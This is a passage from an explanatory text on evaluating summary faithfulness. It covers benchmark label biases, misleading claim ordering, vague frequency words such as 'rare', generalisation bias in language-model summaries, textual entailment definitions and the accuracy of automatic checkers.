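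If people follow the strict rule and the model judges are perfect, the minimum matches the human labels exactly, with a correlation of 1. The mean does slightly worse, with a correlation of about 0.89 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence is faithful with probability 0.8. So if the mean does at least as well as the minimum, that is evidence that people don't follow the strict rule, as long as the judges make few enough mistakes. Mistakes matter because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean much less.

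| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges for which the mean fits human labels better | Flagged sentences that reviewers confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

On HaluEval, the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of 0.39 for the minimum and 0.47 for the mean. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the differences were small and neither was consistently higher. A simulation showed that small differences do not rule out the bias. On AggreFact-CNN, the gap would be only 0.03 even if 60% of the labels came from people who accept a summary when at least half of its sentences are faithful.

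Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the faithful summaries in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. They manually reviewed up to 25 per benchmark and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. The pattern also appeared inside sentences. When a model split 10,270 human-labelled sentences into smaller claims, the mean fitted the labels better for every judge on both datasets. Reviewers confirmed an error in 9 of the 20 flagged sentences they checked. In one, the source recorded only that "the ayes have it", but the summary reported unanimous support.

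The review is good evidence that some "faithful" labels are wrong. The evidence that people average over sentences is weaker, because annotators who reject every summary in which they notice an error would produce a similar pattern if they sometimes overlooked errors. If they notice each error only half the time, they will accept a summary with one error 50% of the time and one with three errors 12.5% of the time, so their labels will also track the share of good sentences. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to watch annotators work or ask them whether they had seen the error.

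HaluEval labels the original reference summaries faithful and altered versions unfaithful, so its labels mostly reflect where a summary came from rather than how annotators judge. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences that the reviewers labelled to measure the judges' accuracy were unclear or fragments, which left 28 usable ones. The judges' estimated error rates were low enough for the test to be valid, but on AggreFact-CNN all five confidence intervals extended above the limit, contrary to the main text. The reviewers were the study's authors, and in the second review they labelled only sentences that all five judges had flagged, so they could tell what the judges had decided.

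Still, a checker can match such labels better by being lenient, so it is safer to ask annotators for a verdict on each claim and have a program apply the strict rule.

### True claims in a misleading text

Correct verdicts on every claim would not be enough, because readers draw conclusions from how claims are put together. *SoK* makes the general point that a logically sound claim can still mislead if readers infer more than the premises support.

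Suppose a patient felt dizzy on Monday and started taking drug A on Tuesday. A note that reads "She started taking drug A. She felt dizzy." contains two true claims, but most readers will conclude that the drug made her dizzy. Two facts from a trial can also mislead when they are placed side by side. A summary might say, "Systolic pressure fell by 8 mmHg with drug A. Of those on the placebo, 4% reported dizziness." Both sentences are faithful to the trial, but together they suggest that dizziness is a problem with the placebo, when it was three times as common with the drug.

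*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark of such texts called MontageLie. GPT-4o mini split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled each list, and the model wrote a new story from it, one event at a time, as if the events had happened in the new order. In the paper's example, a man is violent, his partner leaves him, and she later goes out with someone else. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

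The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events change order. Four events form six pairs, and reversing the whole list swaps all six. The easy versions swap 80–90% of the pairs, and the hardest swap only 5–15%. Two annotators checked 200 of the false stories and found that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of those at each level, and that almost all kept the original events.

Zheng and colleagues scored each checker by AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a correct summary above a false one, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o mini reached 64.2% when it compared whole texts, but only 50.5% with the FActScore method, because it checked each event separately and found nearly all of them in the source. A stronger judge would not help with this method, since even a perfect one would accept every event. Stronger models might do better on whole texts, as the study tested mostly small models from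 2025 or earlier.

DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' method, also checks order. It separates events from fixed facts, checks both against the source, and multiplies the share of correct events by an order score. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order, so a text with four true events and two of its six pairs reversed scores 0.67 instead of 1. DoveScore reached 65.3%, well above the other claim-based methods but only a point above GPT-4o mini reading the whole text. It would catch the note about the dizzy patient, but not the sentences about the placebo, where nothing is out of order.

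An editor can catch more of these cases by writing down what a reader would conclude from the whole text and checking those conclusions as extra claims. "The drug caused the whole fall of 8 mmHg" got onto the trial list this way. That sentence does not appear in the summary, and whether the claim belongs on the list depends on how one reads "cut".

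## Settling what a vague or context-dependent claim says

Nobody can judge a claim true or false until it has a fixed reading. For example, "Side effects were rare" leaves open which side effects it covers and how low a rate counts as rare. A judge who marks it false has already filled in both, often without noticing. A second judge may fill them in differently, which is one reason people disagree about what follows from a text.

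A claim can lack a fixed reading because a word is vague or because its meaning depends on context. "I am over 18" depends on context, since its truth changes with the speaker, but the boundary is exact. "Rare" is both vague and context-dependent. What counts as rare varies by subject, and even within one subject, nobody can say at what rate a side effect stops being rare.

### Words without a sharp boundary

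A word is vague if it has borderline cases, and most ordinary descriptive words do. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, points to logic and mathematics as the places to look for precise terms. Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, whose name comes from the Greek for "heap". Its usual form starts from the thought that one grain of wheat never makes the difference between a heap and something smaller. A version for side effects goes:

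1. A side effect that affects 1 person in a million is rare.
2. If a side effect is rare, then a side effect that affects one more person in a million is also rare.
3. Therefore a side effect that affects 120,000 people in a million is rare.

Applying the second premise 119,999 times gives the conclusion that a side effect is rare even if it affects 120,000 people in a million, which is the 12% rate of dizziness on drug A. Almost nobody would accept that, but rejecting the second premise seems to require an exact number of people at which a side effect stops being rare. *Sorites Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, revised 2025) describes several responses, three of which lead to different designs for a checker that has to judge a borderline rate, such as 1%.

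Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, accept that there is an exact cutoff for "rare". Every claim about rarity is therefore either true or false, but nobody can find the cutoff, because it depends in an unknown way on how all speakers are disposed to use the word. A checker built on this view would answer "true" or "false" in clear cases and "unknown" near the cutoff, where a correct answer would be luck. The main objection is that accepting the view means believing in a cutoff that nobody could ever locate, fixed by a rule that nobody could discover.

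Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, hold that usage never settled where a vague word's boundary lies, so there are many acceptable ways to make the word precise. On this view, a claim is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. This rule is easy to program once someone has chosen the range of acceptable meanings. Suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "rare" run from 0.1% to 5%. A rate of 0.05% is below every cut-off, so "rare" is true of it. A rate of 12% is above every cut-off, so "rare" is false of it. A rate of 1% is below some cut-offs and above others, so the checker returns "neither".

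Such a checker can't always judge the parts of a sentence separately. If a side effect has a rate of 1%, "The side effect was rare or it was not" is true on every acceptable cut-off, although neither half is true on all of them. The main objection to supervaluationism arises in the same way. Every cut-off puts the boundary somewhere, so supervaluationists must accept that there is a number at which side effects stop being rare, but deny that any particular number is the one. The range of acceptable cut-offs is also vague, since one could reasonably ask why it ends at 5% and not 6%.

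Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so "a rate of 1% is rare" might be 0.6 true. Each step in the paradox then loses a tiny amount of truth, and the losses add up. A checker following this view would output the number, but it is hard to justify 0.6 over 0.55. Some cases are also hard to rank on a single scale. The encyclopedia's example is two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness. "Mild" is similar for side effects, since a daily headache and one brief fainting fit differ in more than one way. A score of 60 out of 100 from a judge model could mean that the model is 60% confident in a definite answer or that the claim is 60% true, and readers cannot tell which from the score.

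All three accounts can treat 12% as a clear case, so an editor rarely has to choose between them. They do suggest that a checker needs a third verdict for borderline claims. The supervaluationist account is probably the most useful in practice, because it makes someone write down a range of cut-offs that other people can dispute.

### What the context supplies

Adjectives such as "tall" come in degrees. On analyses like the linguist Christopher Kennedy's, a person is tall if their height exceeds a standard, which usually depends on a comparison class. A man of 1.80 metres is tall for a jockey but short for a basketball player. Other adjectives, such as "full", take their standard from the end of a scale and need no comparison class. "Rare" behaves like "tall", so if a third of patients on similar drugs felt dizzy, a doctor might call dizziness in 12% of patients fairly rare for a drug of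 this kind.

Words such as "everyone" and "all" usually leave unstated which people or things they cover. "Everyone tolerated the drug" might cover everyone who took it or only those who finished the trial. "Side effects" is similarly unclear. If the writer meant all side effects, the 12% of patients who got dizzy contradict the claim. If the writer meant only serious ones, the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim, because it reports only dizziness. The period also matters. If each dizzy patient had one episode in the 12 weeks, a patient's chance of an episode on any given day was about 1 in 700.

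Standards also change during a conversation. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example "France is hexagonal", which is true enough in casual talk but not among mapmakers. He argued that standards tend to adjust so that what people say counts as acceptable, and that they rise more easily than they fall. Once someone has mentioned the irregular coastline, it is hard to go back to calling France a hexagon. A judge who has just read "12%", or a model told to be strictly accurate, will therefore probably apply a higher standard than a patient who reads only the summary.

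The order in which a judge sees cases may matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Diana Raffman's account of a speaker who works through a series of gradually changing cases. At some point the speaker switches from "rare" to "not rare", and is then inclined to reclassify some of the cases just passed. If judges behave like this, one who reads a list of drugs in order of increasing risk could draw the line in a different place from one who reads it in reverse.

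An editor can rewrite a context-dependent claim to include the missing details, for example as "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients on drug A had any side effect during the 12 weeks". The trial clearly contradicts that version. The 1 in 1,000 threshold comes from European regulators' definition of "rare".

### What readers take "rare" and "common" to mean

The European Commission's 2009 guideline on product information for medicines assigns a frequency range to each of five words. According to *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, published by Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, the ranges come from CIOMS III, an international working group. The EMA (2024), the European Union's medicines regulator, still refers companies to the guideline in its template.

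The last column of the table comes from *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect expectations?*, a survey of 1,003 adults in England. The survey used the Commission's combined descriptors, which put a number beside each word.

| Word | Commission's range | Adults who thought such a side effect likely or very likely to happen to them |
|---|---|---|
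| Very common | 10% or more | 51.9% |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 45% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Very rare | Under 0.01% | 4.1% |

By this convention, dizziness on drug A is "very common", and its rate is 120 times the upper limit for "rare". The guideline requires companies to classify a side effect by the percentage of people on the drug who had it, without subtracting the placebo rate. Subtracting the 4% would give 8%, which is "common" instead. The guideline also rules out general reassurances such as "adverse reactions are normally rare", so the last sentence of the trial summary could not appear in official product information.

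A trial of 400 people could not have justified "rare" in this sense, whatever its result. One case among 400 patients is 0.25%, which is "uncommon". If nobody in the trials had a suspected side effect, the guideline uses an upper limit of about 3 divided by the number of people studied. Even if all 400 had taken the drug, that limit would be 0.75%, which is also "uncommon". Reaching "rare" takes more than 3,000 people without a case.

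Readers who see only the words assume much higher numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins to lower cholesterol. On average, they estimated the risk of a "common" side effect at 34.2% when given the word and 8.1% when given the equivalent number. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. A 2014 meta-analysis, *Words or numbers?*, also found that the Commission's words led people to overestimate risk. Across seven comparisons with 532 observations, words affected people's hypothetical decisions about taking the drug more than numbers did.

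Translating from numbers to words produces a different mismatch. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants saw a frequency and chose one of the five words for it. For 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose the official "uncommon". For 1 in 4,000, 34% chose "uncommon" and 24% the official "rare". Readers who consistently took "common" to mean about a third would probably not have called 1 in 200 common. The studies had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that no single conversion table would match how lay people use these words in both directions.

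The statin patients' average estimate for "rare" was 18%, which is higher than the true 12% rate of dizziness in the trial. That doesn't justify passing "Side effects were rare" in the trial summary, because a few very high guesses can pull up an average. In the English survey, only about one person in seventeen thought a "rare" side effect was likely to happen to them. Anyone who appeals to what readers understand therefore has to say whether that means their average estimate, their most common estimate or what they expect to happen to themselves.

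### "Likely"

Probability words have the same problem, and some organisations have also assigned them fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. Language models often use such words, but differently from people and from each other. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how 19 models interpret 11 probability expressions. The models gave the expressions higher probabilities than human norms suggest, and they differed most on "possible". A judge model that interprets "possible" as fairly probable may not flag a summary that turns a possible benefit into a likely one.

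The words that models choose for their own answers may be even harder to interpret. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the mean probability for each phrase. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the mean was 0.71 for "I think", 0.68 for "almost certain", 0.36 for "very likely" and 0 for "likely". For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, it was 0.997 for "likely" and 0.008 for "highly likely". Values that extreme may come from phrases a model used only a few times, so single entries deserve little weight. Still, the phrases don't rank in the order their ordinary meanings suggest. A checker that read every model's "very likely" as, say, 90% would be badly wrong about GPT-4o's science answers, and a conversion table made for one model and subject might not fit another.

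### Claims that give no quantity

"Drug A lowers blood pressure" does not specify how many people's pressure falls, by how much or for how long, even though it contains no vague adjective. Linguists call such sentences *generics*. They generalise without a word such as "all", "most" or "some", and they can be true despite exceptions. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* gives the example "birds can fly", which people accept although penguins cannot. One patient whose pressure rose on drug A would therefore refute "Drug A lowers everyone's blood pressure" but not the generic.

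The trial supports the claim that blood pressure fell by 5 mmHg more on average with the drug than with the placebo, over 12 weeks, in adults aged 40 to 65 with mild high blood pressure and no kidney disease. It doesn't show that the drug works in most patients, since a large effect in some and none in the rest could produce the same average. Whether the general claim about the drug should pass the check depends on which of these a reader would take it to mean.

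Models often introduce generics that are not in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They classed a text's conclusions as generalised if any was a generic, was in the present tense or recommended an action, then compared each summary with its source.

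Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. With a simple request for a summary, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Across three prompts, these models raised the original 20% by 26 to 73 percentage points. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%.

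Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds ratio for generalised conclusions was 4.85, which they describe as "nearly five times more likely". But an odds ratio compares odds, not frequencies. Suppose 50 of 100 human summaries had generalised conclusions, so the odds were 1 to 1. A ratio of 4.85 would then mean that about 83 of 100 model summaries had them, which is a large difference but far less than five times as many.

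The measure may also depend almost entirely on tense. In all eight conditions where Peters and Chin-Yee break down the older models' overgeneralised summaries by type, the total equals the number of summaries that changed from past to present tense. Some of these changes are slight, as when an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". Others clearly matter, as when a trial found a diabetes drug better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar in young people, at particular doses over 26 weeks, and LLaMA called the drug "effective and safe" without giving the doses or the period. Peters and Chin-Yee count both as broader than the source, and did not test whether the evidence justified the broader claims.

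A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how these changes affect readers. It showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated on a five-point scale how widely each conclusion applied, from only the people studied to all people. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics and hedged versions 0.30 lower, so the wording had a modest effect.

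The size of the effect also depended on who was reading. Compared with lay people, psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points lower and biomedical researchers about 0.5 lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.53 higher. A researcher can therefore write a generic with a narrow meaning in mind that a patient, or a model acting as judge, takes more broadly. When asked to choose the best wording for a single significant finding, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. Peters and colleagues did not ask the models to write summaries, so their study was not a replication of the 2025 result, and the models in the 2025 study are now several generations old.

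### Defining the words in advance

The obvious remedy is to define the terms in advance, as the Commission did. Because its table matches words to rates, two judges who agree on the rate must agree on the word, and a program can do the comparison. Any dispute is then about the definition, which people can settle once, before anyone knows which summaries will fail. A good definition also specifies details otherwise left to context, including the period, the patients and whether to subtract the placebo rate.

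Stipulating a definition makes verdicts consistent but not necessarily sensible. An editor who defined "rare" as "under 15%" would pass the trial summary every time. Even a sensible definition helps only readers who know it. *What do we know about communicating risk?*, a 2008 review, questions the assumption that people can tie words to numbers and expect the link to hold. A leaflet that calls a 5% risk "common" is correct by the Commission's table, but the statin study suggests that patients who see only the word may think the risk is about one in three.

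A check against a source can miss differences in how readers interpret a vague word. Suppose the official product information lists nausea as "common" and an AI summary for patients repeats the word. A faithfulness checker will pass the claim because the wording matches, but a doctor reading the product information and a patient reading the summary will probably infer different risks. Checking the claim therefore requires finding out which definition the source used and whether the summary's readers share it.

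Stipulated definitions therefore work best for judges, who can keep the table beside them. Replacing the word with the number is safer in the text itself, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment with 187 people in which absolute frequencies improved accuracy for two of four side effects and increased satisfaction. Adding a number while keeping the word may work less well, since 45% of the adults in the English survey still thought a "common" side effect was likely to happen to them. How much detail a simplified text needs depends on its purpose, but "12 in 100 people felt dizzy, compared with 4 in 100 on the placebo" is short and leaves a checker no vague frequency word to interpret.

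## Checking claims against a source text

Once a claim has a fixed reading, a checker can decide whether the source supports it. This kind of support, called textual entailment, is usually weaker than logical proof. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini organised the first of a series of shared tasks on entailment, in which several teams run their systems on the same data. Their working definition, in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (2006), was that a text T entails a hypothesis H if, typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true. NIST, the US standards institute, still used this wording in its *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011).

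Entailment is directional. A news report that police had recovered "The Scream" by Edvard Munch entails that Munch painted it, but the fact that Munch painted it does not entail that anyone recovered it.

### Support and logical consequence

Logical consequence is stricter, because T implies H only if H is true in every possible circumstance in which T is true. The two relations differ when a conclusion is very probable but not certain. In one pair from the first shared task, the text described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The organisers counted the pair as an entailment, although he could have been wounded in the shootout and died the following year.

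Dagan and colleagues told annotators to accept an inference only if it was very probable and covered the whole hypothesis. Annotators could assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not highly specific knowledge, such as the price Yahoo paid for another company. Many facts fall between these examples. For example, the organisers accepted that a text calling Yemen an Arab state entails that its national language is Arabic. Some readers would know this and others would guess it.

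Two judges agreed on about 80% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.6. The organisers discarded the pairs on which the judges disagreed, and one organiser removed another 13% that might seem controversial. Teams that later labelled parts of the remaining data agreed with the official answers 91% to 96% of the time. Those agreement rates apply only to the pairs that remained, whereas an editor checking a summary cannot discard the hardest third of its claims.

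Linguists objected early on that the task mixed different kinds of inference. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, argued that researchers can define most of these kinds. A sentence may strictly entail something, take it for granted, or suggest it through the speaker's choice of words. "She stopped taking drug A" takes for granted that she had been taking it. "Some patients felt dizzy" suggests that others did not, although the sentence would be true if they all had. Inferences that rely on general knowledge of the world are hard to delimit. Manning (2006), in *Robust Textual Inference*, described a broader task, in which a system draws conclusions from any text as a human would, using common sense as needed. This is closer to what an editor wants, because readers of a summary do not sort their inferences by kind, but it does not specify which human the system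 should resemble.

In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues tested a series of definitions against counterexamples. Defining entailment as logical implication accepts too much, because a self-contradictory text implies everything, so a source with one contradiction would support any summary. It also rejects too much. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically imply that there are Algerians in France, since Paris could have belonged to another country.

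The shared-task definition has counterexamples too. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" will infer that they are reading something, but the text does not entail that. Someone who reads that Charles enjoyed a relaxing bath probably won't think to infer that he has no extreme fear of bathing, yet the text supports it. And someone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets will infer that he most likely lost, although the text leaves the result open.

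Korman and colleagues settled on a definition of entailment that is relative to a group of readers. A text T entails a claim H for a group if a typical member who reads T would be justified in inferring what H asserts from what T asserts. A chemist can infer that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green from a text that says ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green, but most other people cannot. An editor who adopts this definition has to specify the readers first. The word "justified" also leaves room for dispute, because two annotators can agree on what readers would conclude but disagree about whether the text justifies that conclusion.

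Textual entailment does not always carry over from one rewrite to the next. If each version of a text is 90% likely to be true given the version before, and the errors are independent, the chance of no error after four rewrites is only about 66%. A summary of a summary therefore needs checking against the original.

Second, adding information can remove support for a claim. Korman and colleagues give the example of a story in which "the tree was happy" is followed by "But not really." Similarly, many readers of the trial source would conclude from "Systolic pressure fell by 8 mmHg on average with the drug" that the drug lowered pressure by 8 mmHg, but the rest of the sentence, "and by 3 mmHg with the placebo", undermines that conclusion. A checker that retrieves only the best-matching words from a source can therefore accept a claim that the full source does not support.

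### Kinds of automatic checker

The oldest kind of checker still in wide use is the natural language inference model. It takes the source as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. Many of these models classify the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The checker usually accepts the claim if the entailment probability is above a cutoff such as 0.5.

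Most inference models are trained on complete sentences, so they do poorly on unfinished ones. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to judge a summary while another model is still writing it. They count an unfinished text as entailed if some sensible completion of it would be entailed. On one test set, made by planting a single error in good summaries, the model's F1 score for detecting unfaithful text was 78.1, against 72.9 for MiniCheck, an existing checker of similar size. On a second set, with errors that language models had made on their own, the scores were 47.6 and 33.3. The sets differ in other ways, but the drop in scores is a reason to distrust results based only on planted errors.

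Question-and-answer checkers were popular in the early 2020s. They generate questions from the summary, answer each one from the summary and again from the source, and compare the answers. This would catch the earlier summary that swapped the trial's two groups. "By how much did pressure fall with the placebo?" gets the answer 8 mmHg from that summary and 3 mmHg from the source. But the method can miss an error that is built into the question. "By how much did drug A cut systolic pressure?" would probably get 8 mmHg from both texts, because the question assumes that the drug caused the fall.

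Many checkers now use a language model as the judge. The prompt contains the source, the claim and a definition of support, and the model returns a label. Some developers fine-tune a smaller model for this, while others use a general model as it is. Developers can change the standard for support just by rewording the prompt, but if the prompt is vague, the standard depends on the model.

### How much outside knowledge to allow

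Annotators often disagree because nobody has told them how much of their own knowledge they may add to the source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tries to make this limit explicit. It calls the source document D and knowledge of the outside world E, and it writes D ⊨ s when D implies the sentence s. E does not include knowledge of the language. The examples in the table apply the paper's labels to the blood pressure trial.

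| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of each event, relation and state in s | "The trial excluded people with kidney disease" |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but D lacks such an equivalent | "Dizziness was three times as common with the drug" |
| Contradicting | D implies that s is false | "Of those on the drug, 4% reported dizziness" |
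| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor its opposite, and D and E together do not imply s | "Drug A also prevents baldness" |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do | "The trial excluded people with kidney disease, which can itself raise blood pressure" |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of s get different labels | "It cut systolic pressure by 8 mmHg" |

A further label covers sentences that state no fact, such as "Would you like to learn more?"

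The main example of an out-dependent sentence comes from a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the story, in 1963 he became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket, and by 1986 he had six. A model's summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. This is true, and an annotator who follows golf would call it faithful, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. An annotator who doesn't follow golf would find no support for it in the text. The out-dependent label lets both record that the sentence needs a fact from outside the document.

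These definitions are less exact than their logical notation suggests, because annotators still decide by reading whether D implies s. The boundary between E and knowledge of the language is also uncertain. One could argue that "green jacket" simply means the Masters prize in a golf report, which would make the sentence implicitly supported. In practice, E was whatever the annotators could find with a Bing search and back up with a link to a reliable website.

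The fabricated label also covers both claims that outside evidence refutes and claims that nobody can confirm, which an editor might want to keep apart. The scheme assumes that D and E do not contradict each other, so it gives no clear guidance on a source that contains a factual error.

### How well checkers do

Ding and colleagues applied these labels to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries written by models including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. They labelled 61% of the sentences explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 12% fabricated, 9% out-dependent and less than 1% ambiguous. Unfaithful sentences, meaning fabricated or contradicting ones, made up 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences, 6% of GPT-5's and 32% of Qwen3-8B's. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous, so how a checker treats unclear sentences affects more of that model's text than outright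 errors do.

Ding and colleagues then tested automatic detectors on the clear cases, leaving out the out-dependent, ambiguous and no-fact sentences. The table shows a selection. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful sentences that the detector accepts and the share of unfaithful sentences that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Type | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Rejections that were correct |
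|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | General model | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | General model | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General model | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |
| Lynx 70B | Fine-tuned judge | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| InFusE | Inference model with retrieval | 46.8% | 38.0% | 14.4% |

Even the best detector missed 28% of the unfaithful sentences, and a quarter of its rejections were false alarms. It was given the web pages that the annotators had saved while labelling, so a checker that had to find its own evidence might do worse. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because it was one of five models that Ding and colleagues used to find labelling mistakes. The annotators reviewed a label whenever any of the five disagreed with it, so a mistake that all five shared went unreviewed and later counted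 in GPT-5's favour. Newer models may do better, but they need testing on labels that they did not help to correct.

All the general models were bad at recognising out-dependent sentences and mostly classed them as faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly used their own knowledge. For example, a judge model with knowledge of golf may label the Nicklaus sentence as supported by a document that never mentions who gets a green jacket. The web pages made GPT-5's out-dependent labels more precise but did not help it find more of these sentences.

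The "explicitly supported" label helps divide the work between a model and a person. When Ding and colleagues kept only the sentences that GPT-5 with web pages had given this label, they kept more than 60% of all sentences, and under 4% of those kept were unfaithful. In a text of 100 sentences, an editor could skip about 60, accept that one or two of them might be wrong, and check the rest against the source.

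### The fall of 8 mmHg

A single verdict is sometimes not enough for a sentence with two readings, such as the trial summary's claim that drug A "cut systolic pressure by 8 mmHg". The source explicitly supports this claim if it means that pressure fell by an average of 8 mmHg in patients on the drug.

If "cut" describes the drug's effect, the claim is unfaithful. Pressure also fell by 3 mmHg with the placebo, so the best estimate of the drug's effect is 8 − 3 = 5 mmHg, and the summary overstates it by 60%. The subtraction assumes that the placebo group shows roughly what would have happened without the drug. If knowing this is part of understanding the word "placebo", the source contradicts the claim. If it counts as outside knowledge, the claim is fabricated, because the source alone neither supports it nor rules it out. The summary's sentence is therefore either explicitly supported or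 unfaithful, depending on what "cut" means.

An editor should reject the sentence if readers are likely to take it as a claim about the drug's effect, even though the other reading is accurate. The simplest correction is "Systolic pressure fell by 8 mmHg with drug A and by 3 mmHg with the placebo", which the source explicitly supports. "Pressure fell by 5 mmHg more with the drug than with the placebo" is also faithful, but the source supports it only implicitly, since the checker has to subtract.

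### Support and truth

If the trial report had misprinted the 8 mmHg as 18, a summary would have to give the false figure to be faithful to the report. Many researchers nevertheless use "hallucination" for both false and unfaithful statements.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the difference matters when models answer factual questions. The test sets supply a short reference answer R for each question, and an automatic checker compares the model's answer with it. Valjakka and colleagues define two standards:

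- Reference faithfulness: an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that R does not support.
- Factual correctness: an answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that R contradicts, or a specific claim that is false.

Suppose the question is who painted "The Scream" and the reference answer is "Edvard Munch". The answer "Edvard Munch, in 1893" is correct, but its date is unsupported because the reference gives none. In the answer "Edvard Munch, in 1793", the date is both unsupported and wrong.

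Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models. One annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where necessary. A second annotator labelled 300 of them, and the two reached a kappa of 0.81. The first annotator judged 499 answers correct. An inference model that compared each answer with the reference rejected 468 of those 499, because most of the answers included information that the reference did not.

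Language-model judges did better if the prompt described the right standard. The table adds up the results for all three sets of answers.

| Judge | Prompt | Correct answers rejected (of 499) | Wrong answers accepted (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reference faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reference faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 54 | 58 |

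Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have allowed true additions even under the first prompt, while GPT-5.4 applied it strictly. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why. They tested whether the second prompt worked better only because it was more detailed. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, neither adding structure to the faithfulness prompt nor shortening the second prompt made a detectable difference, so the improvement came from the standard the second prompt set. When they removed the extra details from answers and judged them again with the faithfulness prompt, the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

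Clearer instructions did not help every judge. With the factual correctness prompt, the small Llama-3-8B model accepted 260 of the 401 wrong answers, although it had passed a check on simple made-up cases.

The 381 rejections by GPT-5.4 are errors only if the goal is factual correctness. Readers expect every statement in a summary to come from the source, so a strict judge may be what the editor wants. Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to question answering for this reason. Their own standard can also reject correct answers, because it rejects any answer that contradicts the reference, even when the reference is wrong.

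People do not always stay within the source, even when they write summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. They scored the summaries with four claim-based checkers, including FActScore and SAFE. When the checkers could use only the source, the human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the model average on four of the datasets. On the fifth, SciNews, in which writers summarise research papers for the general public, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models scored between 0.724 and 0.752.

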